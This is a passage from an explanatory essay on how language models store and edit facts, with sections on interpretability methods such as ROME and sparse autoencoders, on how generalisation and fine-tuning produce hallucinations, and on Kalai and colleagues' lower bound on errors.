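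Superposition explains why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Suppose each of the two dimensions is a neuron, and the first lines up with Japan. It then responds with 1 to Japan, 0.31 to both opera and rain, and −0.81 to both chess and tax, so no single topic accounts for its behaviour. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The information is still there, but it lies in directions that combine neurons, and nothing in the weights labels these directions.

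Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that even a complete list of features would not explain how a model computes, because a researcher also needs the connections between the features in one layer and those in the next. The overlaps between features create spurious connections. In the pentagon, Japan appears to support opera with a strength of 0.31, though the link gave no benefit in training. Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive both times, while the spurious ones varied independently between the two runs.

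Discarding weak connections doesn't solve this. Olah and colleagues designed a more complicated network to resemble what they had seen in a real language model, and some of its useful connections were no stronger than spurious ones. A more principled test is to remove each connection and see whether the network makes more errors. But the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features, so ten million features would have 100 trillion connections. They already work with tens of millions of features and worry that they will need billions. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

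### Finding a fact and changing it

Someone who could read where a model stores a fact should be able to change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried both steps. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In a normal run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal activity.
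2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
3. They keep the noise but restore the saved activity at one position in one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activity carried information the answer needed.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activity at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, the most for any layer at that token. When Meng and colleagues restored the contributions of MLP layers and attention separately at that token, the MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name.

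Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second table of one MLP layer as an associative memory, like the three-fact memory for France, Japan and Kenya. To edit a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the researchers first need its key k\*. They get it by averaging the layer's activity at the end of the name over 50 short random texts. Then they search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer without much changing how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". The edit is

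W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The difference v\* − Wk\* is the change needed in the output for the key k\*. The matrix C is K Kᵀ, where K contains the keys of all the facts. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions that other facts use. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

The three-fact memory shows why this correction matters. Its scores for Japan are 0 for Paris, 1 for Tokyo and 0.6 for Nairobi. To change the answer to Paris, with scores of 1, 0 and 0, we need to add (1, −1, −0.6). If we stored that change under Japan's key, (0, 1, 0), Kenya's scores would also change, by 0.6 times as much, because the two keys overlap. Nairobi's score for Kenya would fall from 1 to 0.64, and Paris's would rise from 0 to 0.6. ROME's formula replaces Japan's key with (0, 1, −0.75), which has a dot product of zero with both Kenya's key, (0, 0.6, 0.8),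 and France's, so neither country's scores change.

ROME can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes how this single edit carries over to other prompts, such as one about travelling to the tower from Berlin. Meng and colleagues also tested the method on thousands of false facts. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the old one for nearly every edited prompt and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

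These results do not prove that researchers had found where the facts were, because tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict whether editing that layer will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts that GPT-J gets right and edited each one in several different layers. The edits worked no better in the layers where tracing placed the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

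Hase and colleagues found that tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. ROME alone might have left little to explain, since it raised the new answer's probability by more than 96% of the possible amount in every layer tested except the last. But the pattern also held for other measures, such as success on paraphrases, for other editing methods, and for erasing or strengthening facts, where location ought to matter more. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, and middle layers do work well on average, but tracing gives almost no further guidance about where to edit an individual fact.

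Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Since each layer adds to a running sum, a strong enough addition for Rome could outweigh what the model still adds for Paris. A successful edit would then show that researchers can change the answer, but not that they have found or removed the original fact. The experiments cover short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

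Edits are easier to find than the facts they override. A ROME edit adds a table that is the product of one column and one row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how this regularity can reveal which layer and which relation were edited. Researchers can recognise the edit because they know the formula that produced it, but they have no such formula for the facts a model learned in training.

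### Side effects

If a database stores the Eiffel Tower's city and, separately, each city's country, changing the tower's city to Rome also places it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark for such consequences and found that leading methods for editing language models often fail to produce them. ROME also works in only one direction. After an edit to the statement that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark, the model can still give the old answer when the prompt starts from Seattle, so Meng and colleagues need a second edit.

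An edit can also change facts that it should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) calls these unwanted changes the "ripple effect", and writes the total change in a model's knowledge as the intended change plus the ripple effect. The other paper uses the same term for the opposite problem, in which an edit fails to make changes that it should.

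The damage accumulates when someone edits the same model repeatedly. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, report that ROME and a related method, MEMIT, make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. They derived the reason from ROME's formula. After n edits, the output for an unrelated fact j has changed by

Σᵢ p(kᵢ, kⱼ) δᵢ

where δᵢ is the change that edit i made to its own fact, and p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkⱼ / (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀkᵢ measures the overlap that remains after ROME's correction. Unrelated facts are completely safe only if p is zero.

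In the three-fact memory, p is zero for every pair because three keys fit into three dimensions without depending on one another. With a fourth fact, p can't be zero for every pair. Suppose we add Peru with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0) and recalculate C. An edit to Japan still doesn't affect Kenya, but 59% of the change reaches Peru, and 35% reaches France with the opposite sign. The formula minimizes the total damage but can't eliminate it.

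Hu and colleagues measured the overlap p between 128 facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. They found overlap in every layer of every model they examined. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large, so an edit will leave most facts nearly intact and disturb some of them considerably. Larger models had less overlap. These results extend the evidence for superposition beyond toy networks, but they concern the keys of facts, adjusted for C, rather than the features that Elhage and colleagues studied.

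Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. Their derivation shows that edits of this type must cause some damage when keys overlap, but it doesn't rule out other causes of the collapse. It also doesn't apply to methods that keep corrections in a separate memory and leave the weights unchanged, though Hu and colleagues note that those methods usually generalise poorly and need more storage with every edit.

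### Looking up without intermediate steps

Editing a fact in a model requires only a rough account of where the model recalls it. In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to fully explain one simple case. Pythia 2.8B, an open model, can name the sport played by each of 1,500 real athletes. By disabling other components, the team narrowed the look-up to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. These layers reliably produced the sport from the tokens of an athlete's name, but the team could not explain how they did it.

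They then argued that a full explanation may not exist. They distinguished features that describe one example, such as "is Michael Jordan", from features that many examples share, such as "first name is George". Shared features make a calculation readable. A network that classifies photographs may have a neuron that detects vertical edges, which helps to explain the result because edges are useful for recognising many different objects. But if no pattern links athletes' names to their sports, shared features of the names can't help to find the sport. A neuron involved in the look-up might respond with 3 to LeBron James, 1 to Aaron Judge, and some other number to each other athlete. The simplest complete description of that neuron would be the full list of numbers.

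The whole network is then a sum of such lists, which training adjusts so that the right sport gets the highest total. Google DeepMind's team point out that an ordinary look-up table has no internal steps to interpret either. But a database table is much easier to use, because someone can print it and see every entry. The researchers could produce such a table for the network only by entering each name and recording the answer, so they had to know which names to try.

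The argument applies fully only to facts with no pattern, and many facts are partly predictable. Most English plurals end in "s", so a model has to memorise only exceptions such as "children", and readable features could exist for the regular part. Even the athletes' sports are slightly predictable, since the last token of a name gives some information about the sport. The team's failure is also weaker evidence than the argument, because they rejected several specific hypotheses about how the layers might work but hadn't ruled out similar alternatives to each one.

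### What other tools recover

Researchers can still learn a good deal about a model without explaining how it looks up a fact. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers interpret each direction by looking at the texts that activate it. Olah and colleagues describe earlier work that used this method on a small language model and found directions for Hebrew text and for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

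A sparse autoencoder can therefore show which features are active when a model reads about Michael Jordan, but not how the MLP layers got from the name to "basketball". It also needs a text to work on, so it can't list everything stored in the weights. A feature for an obscure person will appear only if the autoencoder's list of directions is long enough to include one for that person.

Attribution graphs go further by tracing how active features influence one another and the final answer. Each graph explains a single prompt. Olah and colleagues say they adopted this approach largely to avoid interference weights, since a graph only has to include the connections that matter for its prompt. A graph for "The capital of Japan is" could show which features supported "Tokyo", but not what happens when the model gets a different question about Japan.

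Different methods can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, made attribution graphs for GPT-2 Small on a task that requires it to produce a number larger than a number in the prompt. The graphs contained relevant and understandable features, including an unexpected one for whether a number is odd or even, but they differed in some respects from the mechanism that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 with another method. GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards and the task involves a rule, so the result gives little reason to expect clear graphs for arbitrary facts in large models.

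Other tools are meant to connect an answer to the training text. Influence functions, which Google DeepMind's team recommend exploring, estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a particular training text had counted for more or less. They help explain why a model gives an answer, but not how it calculates it. Thousands of texts would probably share the influence on a fact like Japan's capital, so no single one would be the source.

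Searching the training data for the words of an answer is simpler. If a search found no text that expands PGGB as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", that would be good evidence that DeepSeek composed the phrase itself. But the search would miss a source that used different words, and a match would show only that the model could have learned the phrase there.

### Does opacity cause hallucination?

It is tempting to explain hallucination by the fact that nobody can read a model's knowledge. Spelled out, the argument runs:

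1. People cannot read the facts stored in a model's weights.
2. If people cannot read them, the model has no way to tell whether it has a given fact.
3. A model that cannot tell whether it has a fact will answer anyway.
4. Therefore the model hallucinates.

For the most part, the knowledge stored in current models can't be read off their weights. Researchers can trace some facts and decode some features, but they can't list what a model has stored.

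Even if researchers can't read a language model's stored knowledge off its weights, the model could still have a mechanism that responds to unfamiliar names. People often realise that they don't know something, although nobody can read their memories from brain tissue.

The third premise depends on how developers build and train the system. Farquhar and colleagues' method of sampling ten answers and comparing their meanings requires no access to the weights. A program could use it to withhold an answer whenever the ten disagree, which would reduce arbitrary errors while leaving the system as opaque as before. Post-training also reduces hallucination without making the weights any easier to read. And the 24 models that Wu and colleagues tested had different error rates even though nobody can read the facts stored in any of them, so opacity alone can't explain the differences.

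Readable systems can also give false answers. We know where each of the nine numbers in the three-fact memory came from, yet it returns Nairobi for Freedonia, which it has no entry for. The trigram models of the 1980s were tables of word frequencies that anyone could inspect, and they produced many false sentences.

Overlapping directions in superposition make the weights harder to read, and they can also push a wrong answer above the right one, as in the pentagon, where Japan and chess together looked like opera. That error comes from interference and would remain even if researchers could identify every feature. Opacity and error may therefore appear together more often than either causes the other. No experiment described here measures how many hallucinations in large models come from interference.

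It is easier to defend the weaker claim that opacity makes hallucinations hard to find and repair, so more of them persist. If a model has learned a wrong date for a battle, its developers can't search the weights for the error. Once a user reports it, the developers can edit the model, but they then have to check paraphrases, related facts and unrelated facts to find out what else changed. With hundreds of corrections, the interference that Hu and colleagues describe becomes a serious problem.

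Even a perfect repair tool would leave many hallucinations in place. It could correct a wrong date, but if the model never stored a birthday, somebody would have to supply it or change how the model responds when it lacks an answer. Meng and colleagues observed that even after they had successfully changed a stored fact, the model still generated plausible new claims that had no basis in evidence and were probably false.

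The opacity of the weights affects auditing most clearly. An auditor can search a database for a person's name and read the record. To audit a language model, the auditor has to ask it questions, and the answers depend on the wording. The auditor can ask only about people who come to mind, since the weights provide no list of people the model will say false things about.

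## How generalisation produces new content, both true and false

Much of what a language model writes appears nowhere in its training text, so an auditor with a complete list of the facts in its weights still wouldn't know everything the model might say. The model produces this new content, both true and false, by applying what it learned about some cases to others.

### Memorising, generalising and fabricating

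A model memorises when it learns to reproduce something from its training text. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for reproducing exact wording, and distinguishes this from knowledge, which a model has if it can use a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" in sentences other than the one it was trained on. A model generalises when it applies a pattern from its training text to a case that the text did not cover. It fabricates when this generalisation produces a hallucination.

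Suppose the only thing the training text says about Raul is that he lives in Paris. If asked which language he speaks, a model may answer "French" because other people in the text who live in Paris speak French. If the text also happens to mention several Parisians who program in Java, the model may answer that Raul programs in Java. In both cases, it applies a pattern found in other people to Raul. The first answer is probably true because living in Paris and speaking French are connected in the world. The model produces the Java answer by the same calculation, which doesn't check whether the connection is real.

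Any statement that a model hasn't copied from its training text or its context must come from associations like these. Sampling adds variety only by choosing among continuations that the associations already make likely.

### Inferring a second fact from the first

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat real and arbitrary connections alike. The paper calls this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning, because the model combines facts it learned in training that are not in its context.

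Researchers made up 100 names, split them into five groups of 20, and gave each group a pair of attributes. For example, everyone in one group might be born in Brazil and write code in Assembly. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, which means they trained existing models further on a small set of examples. These examples gave the first attribute for all 100 people but the second for only four people in each group. The researchers then tested whether the models could predict the second attribute for the other 80.

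One version of the experiment paired cities with the languages people speak there. Another shuffled the languages, so that Paris was paired with Mandarin. The other three used arbitrary pairs. The score is the average rank of the intended answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model ranked it first. A model that ranked the languages above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 2.

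| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

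All five models extended the real connection to new people almost perfectly, probably because they had already learned it in pretraining. They also extended most of the arbitrary connections. Of the 20 scores for false or arbitrary pairs, 17 were better than guessing, though a few only slightly, and two of Qwen's were worse. These scores are somewhat inflated because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and reported the one with the best test result.

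They repeated the experiment with 500 real people and ten random pairs of birthplace and sport, giving both attributes for half of the people. Random guessing among the ten sports would give an average rank of 4.5, and the models' average ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30. Llama's average of 2.29 had a standard error of 4.26, so it is not good evidence either way.

Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary inferences hallucinations, but they were reasonable given the training examples. In those examples, everyone born in Brazil whose programming language was given used Assembly. A person who had read only those sentences might have guessed the same. The experiment shows that a model can learn a false rule from a few coincidences, but not how many hallucinations in ordinary use arise this way.

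### Why training fills the gap

Many different settings of the weights would fit the same training examples. Huang and colleagues explain the inferences by which of these settings gradient descent prefers. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the penalty for wrong predictions. A table of scores for two people and two answers shows the idea:

| | Ana | Raul |
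|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | x |

In the training text, both live in Paris and Ana speaks French, but x is not specified. If training minimises the sum of the squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm), which is 3 + x², then x will be 0, and the model will have memorised its examples without generalising to Raul.

Now suppose that training minimises the nuclear norm instead. This is the sum of the table's singular values, and it tends to be small when all the rows are multiples of a few patterns. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this table is

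√(4 + (1 − x)²)

which is smallest at x = 1. The model then gives "French" as high a score for Raul as for Ana. If the second row were "Programs in Java", the arithmetic would be identical.

The preference depends on how the model stores the table. In a transformer, each attention head has two tables, the value and output matrices, whose product determines the scores. For a one-layer transformer with fixed attention weights, Huang and colleagues prove that training the two tables separately favours a small nuclear norm. Training a single merged table favours a small Frobenius norm, even though the merged table can represent exactly the same scores.

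They also trained both versions on 80 people and 20 pairs of attributes, giving both attributes for one person in four. Both versions learned the training examples perfectly. The version with two tables also predicted the missing attributes, while the merged version did no better than guessing among the 20 possible answers.

The theory also explains why so few examples are enough. If m people in a group appear with both attributes and n appear with only the first, the right answer for the n people leads every other answer by at least

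min(√(m/n), 1)

on a scale where the lead for training examples is at least 1. With four and 16 people, as in the experiment with invented names, the lead is at least 0.5. It is positive even with a single example. However, the proof covers a simplified transformer with no MLP layer, so other mechanisms may contribute in large models.

### When confident errors appear in training

Zucchet and colleagues looked at when false answers about strangers first appear. They trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. They tested each person's details in sentence patterns that the model had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence would not help. The models learned in three phases:

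1. They quickly learned how common each answer was overall, such as what share of people were born in Shanghai, but nothing about individuals.
2. Their performance then stayed flat for a period that was almost proportional to the number of people. During this time they developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer goes. When the researchers supplied a new model with attention patterns from a model that had finished this phase, the flat period disappeared.
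3. They learned the details of individual people.

Making some people appear more often than others shortened the second phase but slowed the third. The models learned more in total when they trained first on a subset of people and then on everyone.

Zucchet and colleagues also asked the models about people who were not in the training text. The best a model can do for such a person is to give each answer a probability equal to its overall frequency, such as 0.5% each for 200 equally common birthplaces. The models did this until the third phase, when they began to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers. These confident errors appeared at the same time as knowledge of the people in the training text.

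A model in the first phase would also usually be wrong about a stranger's birthplace, because it would have to pick one of the 200, but its low probabilities would show that it was guessing. By the third phase, the model has learned to produce attributes from names, even unfamiliar ones, much as the three-fact memory returned Nairobi for Freedonia. The models were still less confident about strangers than about people they had learned, so their confidence still gave some indication that they were guessing.

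### Training a finished model on new facts

Fine-tuning a model on missing facts can make it lose facts it already knew. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about new people, it lost much of what it knew about the original ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the eventual loss but not the initial drop. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP network without attention behaved similarly, so the researchers concluded that the new facts were corrupting associations in the MLP layers.

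Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied the same problem with real facts and PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

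The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. If the researchers stopped training when performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the examples, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With 50 passes the model learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

K is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the set is unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves.

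The damage extended to facts that the model had previously recalled easily. It answered 55.8% of questions about those facts correctly after 50 training passes on unknown facts alone, compared with 98.4% after the same training on well-known facts. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination.

One explanation is that this training teaches a model to guess, since it rewards answers the model has no basis for. Another is that the new facts interfere with old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that interference was a main cause, and that a model forgot more when the new facts overlapped more with those it had stored. Cross-talk limits associative memories in the same way. Freezing some of a model's parameters protects its old knowledge if it only needs to learn a new task. If it has to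 learn new facts, training it to keep its output probabilities close to their earlier values reduces forgetting.

Two findings cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also support the first explanation. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from their fine-tuning. If those examples all gave specific answers, the model would give specific answers to unfamiliar questions too. Sun and colleagues found that the words of a newly learned answer became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

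### How a common association displaces a rarer one

A model can also fail to use a fact because it has learned a similar one better. Alexei Leonov was the first person to walk in space, and Svetlana Savitskaya was the first woman to do so. Suppose the training text mentions Leonov's walk 50 times as often as Savitskaya's. In a question about the first woman to walk in space, the words "first" and "walk in space" favour Leonov by 50 to 1, so the word "woman" has to favour Savitskaya by more than 50 to 1. If the model gives that word too little weight, it will answer "Leonov".

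*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) defines this kind of error formally. Two sets of training statements share some words, X. In the larger set, X appears with the words a and the answer is Yₐ, while in the smaller set, X appears with the words b and the answer is Y_b. Overshadowing occurs when a prompt containing X and b produces Yₐ instead of Y_b. In the example above, b is "woman" and Yₐ is "Leonov".

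*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) tests for overshadowing by removing part of the prompt and comparing the model's probabilities before and after. If removing "woman" hardly changes them, the model was giving the word little weight, so the answer is probably wrong. This test can flag an error before the model writes anything.

False answers that draw on a real association can involve famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers from Llama-3-8B into correct ones, false ones that drew on a real association with the subject, and false ones that did not. False answers based on a real association occurred mainly with popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views, they made up only 1% of answers, and correct answers made up 5%. The model's internal description of the subject was about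 as strong when it made these errors as when it answered correctly, but weaker when it gave false answers without a real association. A detector that looks for unfamiliar subjects would therefore miss errors like the one about Leonov.

Frequent use of learned links can also create false associations. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, model a language model's knowledge as a network of entities joined by these links. Late in training, frequently used chains of links collapse into shortcuts. For example, a model that often goes from a company to its founder and then to the founder's birthplace could link the company directly to that town and name the town as the company's headquarters.

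### An invented reference

Suppose a user asks for a paper on how language models store birthdays, and the model replies with this reference, which we made up for illustration:

Marchetti, L. and Osei, K. (2021). Temporal attribute recall in pretrained language models. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 9, 412–428.

The journal is real. The model could have produced every part of the reference by generalising from real ones:

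| Part | What a pattern can supply | What the model has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Plausible surnames and initials | Who wrote the paper |
| Title | The usual length and vocabulary | Whether a paper has this title |
| Journal | A journal that covers the subject | Whether it published this paper |
| Year and volume | The journal publishes one volume a year, and volume 9 is from 2021 | When the paper appeared |
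| Pages | A range of typical length | The actual pages |

The year and volume agree because a rule connects them, but no rule determines which authors go with which title. If the model has stored that pairing for a real paper, it may reproduce it. Otherwise, it can still generate each part to fit the ones before it, as in the invented expansions of PGGB.

If a model chooses each part of a reference independently, the paper it cites is very unlikely to exist. With 200 plausible pairs of authors, 500 titles, ten years and five journals, there are five million possible references. If 50 of them are real, the model would produce a real one once in 100,000 attempts on average. It would get the format right almost every time, so readers can't tell from the format whether the paper exists.

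Models invent references to academic papers even though, as Kalai and colleagues point out, publications are usually mentioned several times, on the author's web page and CV, on publication servers, and in other papers' reference lists. Their lower bound on errors depends on facts that appear only once in the training text, so it does not readily explain these invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to represent this information, since a database of titles built from the same training text would be more reliable.

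*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined how well models attribute papers to their authors and found that errors were related to how prevalent a paper was. More capable models improved mainly on well-known papers and remained about as unreliable on obscure ones. The study also tested whether models could recognise the right authors, and examined their internal activity before they answered. It concluded that models often store the names of an obscure paper's authors but can't reliably retrieve them. This supports the idea that several mentions may get a fact into the weights without making it easy to recall.

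### Invented cases in court

Legal citations have the same structure. The court, year, volume and two parties' names all follow conventions, but the model has to remember which of them belong together. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal proceedings. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. At the end of 2025 the total was about 712, with about 90% of the decisions dating from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

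These figures count court decisions rather than filings, and Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore misses invented citations that nobody noticed. Some entries involve false quotations or misrepresented judgments rather than nonexistent cases. The growth could reflect wider use of AI, more careful checking by judges and opponents, or both, and the database can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented cases.

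Most of the people responsible are lawyers or people representing themselves, but one was an arbitrator, whose award a Quebec court annulled in April 2026 because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Is hallucination the price of creativity?

If one process produces both new truths and new falsehoods, it may seem that we can't have creativity without hallucination. On this view, a model that could not invent a reference could not write a new story or suggest a new hypothesis either.

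Without generalisation, a model could only repeat its training text. It couldn't translate a new sentence, write a program to a user's specification, or even answer a familiar question phrased in a new way. The merged-table transformer that Huang and colleagues trained had a similar limitation on a small scale. It learned no false connections between attributes, but it couldn't learn true ones either. It would still be wrong 95% of the time if it had to name one of the 20 possible answers for a new person.

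Theoretical work also points to a trade-off between validity and coverage. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites Kalavasis and colleagues, who found this trade-off in systems that learn to generate text from examples. A system that avoids all invalid statements may have to leave out many valid ones.

But the creativity argument works only if a model has to assert whatever it can generate. Although a model has to generalise to come up with a possible answer, it doesn't have to present that answer as a fact, and leaving it out is often acceptable. For example, a model can write a story in which Marchetti and Osei publish a paper, and still tell a user who wants a real reference that it doesn't know one.

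Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold its answer if it judged the two responses inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Abstaining therefore prevented most of the false answers but also withheld about one in seven correct ones, without changing the model's ability to generalise.

The creativity argument is stronger for the remaining errors. If a model has learned a false connection between Brazil and Assembly, its two answers may well agree, so someone has to check the connection against evidence from outside the model.

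## Facts that follow no pattern, and the lower bound on errors

Models generalise reliably only where facts follow a pattern. Spelling follows a pattern because the same words recur throughout the training text, so a pretrained model rarely misspells anything, even in a new sentence. Country capitals follow no rule, but a model can memorise them because there are only about 200 and the training text repeats them constantly. A private person's birthday also follows no rule, and the training text may mention it only once, perhaps in an obituary. If the text never mentions it, the model can only guess.

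In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three of the preprint's four authors worked at OpenAI. The later version, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes the PGGB test.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls facts like birthdays arbitrary. In its formal definition, each question has a list of possible answers, and one is chosen at random to be correct, independently of every other question. So knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. Real birthdays nearly fit this definition, though twins usually share one.

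Other errors occur on questions that can be answered by following a rule, such as counting letters. A better model can fix these errors, whereas no model can work out a birthday it has never seen. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

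### From writing statements to judging them

It isn't obvious that pretraining on entirely true text should produce false statements. A model that repeated its training documents word for word would make no errors, and neither would one that answered everything with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained model will make errors anyway, by comparing the task of writing statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. The argument starts as follows:

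1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
2. Create a test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the text the model learns from. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random.
3. Use the language model as a classifier. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, label the statement valid. Otherwise, label it an error.
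4. Measure the share of test items that this classifier labels wrongly. Kalai and colleagues call it err_iiv, for "is it valid".

Theorem 1 then holds for any language model:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in real text:

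δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

T is the set of statements above the threshold, p̂ is the model's probability and p is the true one.

The proof of the theorem considers the two mistakes the classifier can make. One is accepting a false statement, which means the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

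Suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up a fifth of real text. A fifth of a calibrated model's output must then consist of statements below the threshold. At most |V| of these statements are true, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements can make up only a little of that fifth and errors make up the rest.

An invented example shows how close the bound can be. Suppose a body of text consists only of birthday statements about 1,000 people, who all appear equally often. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays. It has no information about the other 200 people except that they appear as often as everyone else. There are 365,000 plausible statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors.

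The model gives each birthday it knows a probability of 1 in 1,000. For each person whose birthday it doesn't know, it divides the same probability evenly among 365 dates, so each date gets 1 in 365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the classifier rejects all of these dates, including the 200 correct ones. Those 200 dates make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv = 0.1. Since |V|/|E| is 0.0027 and δ is zero, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 0.197. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

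### Why pretraining favours calibration

The model in this example could avoid all errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then put all its probability on the 800 birthdays it knows, though these make up only 80% of real text. That makes δ equal to 0.2, and the lower bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore allows an error-free model, provided it is miscalibrated.

Kalai and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. A stricter one is that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. The theorem requires much less than the stricter version, because δ compares the model with real text at a single threshold. Even a model that has learned no facts and gives every plausible statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

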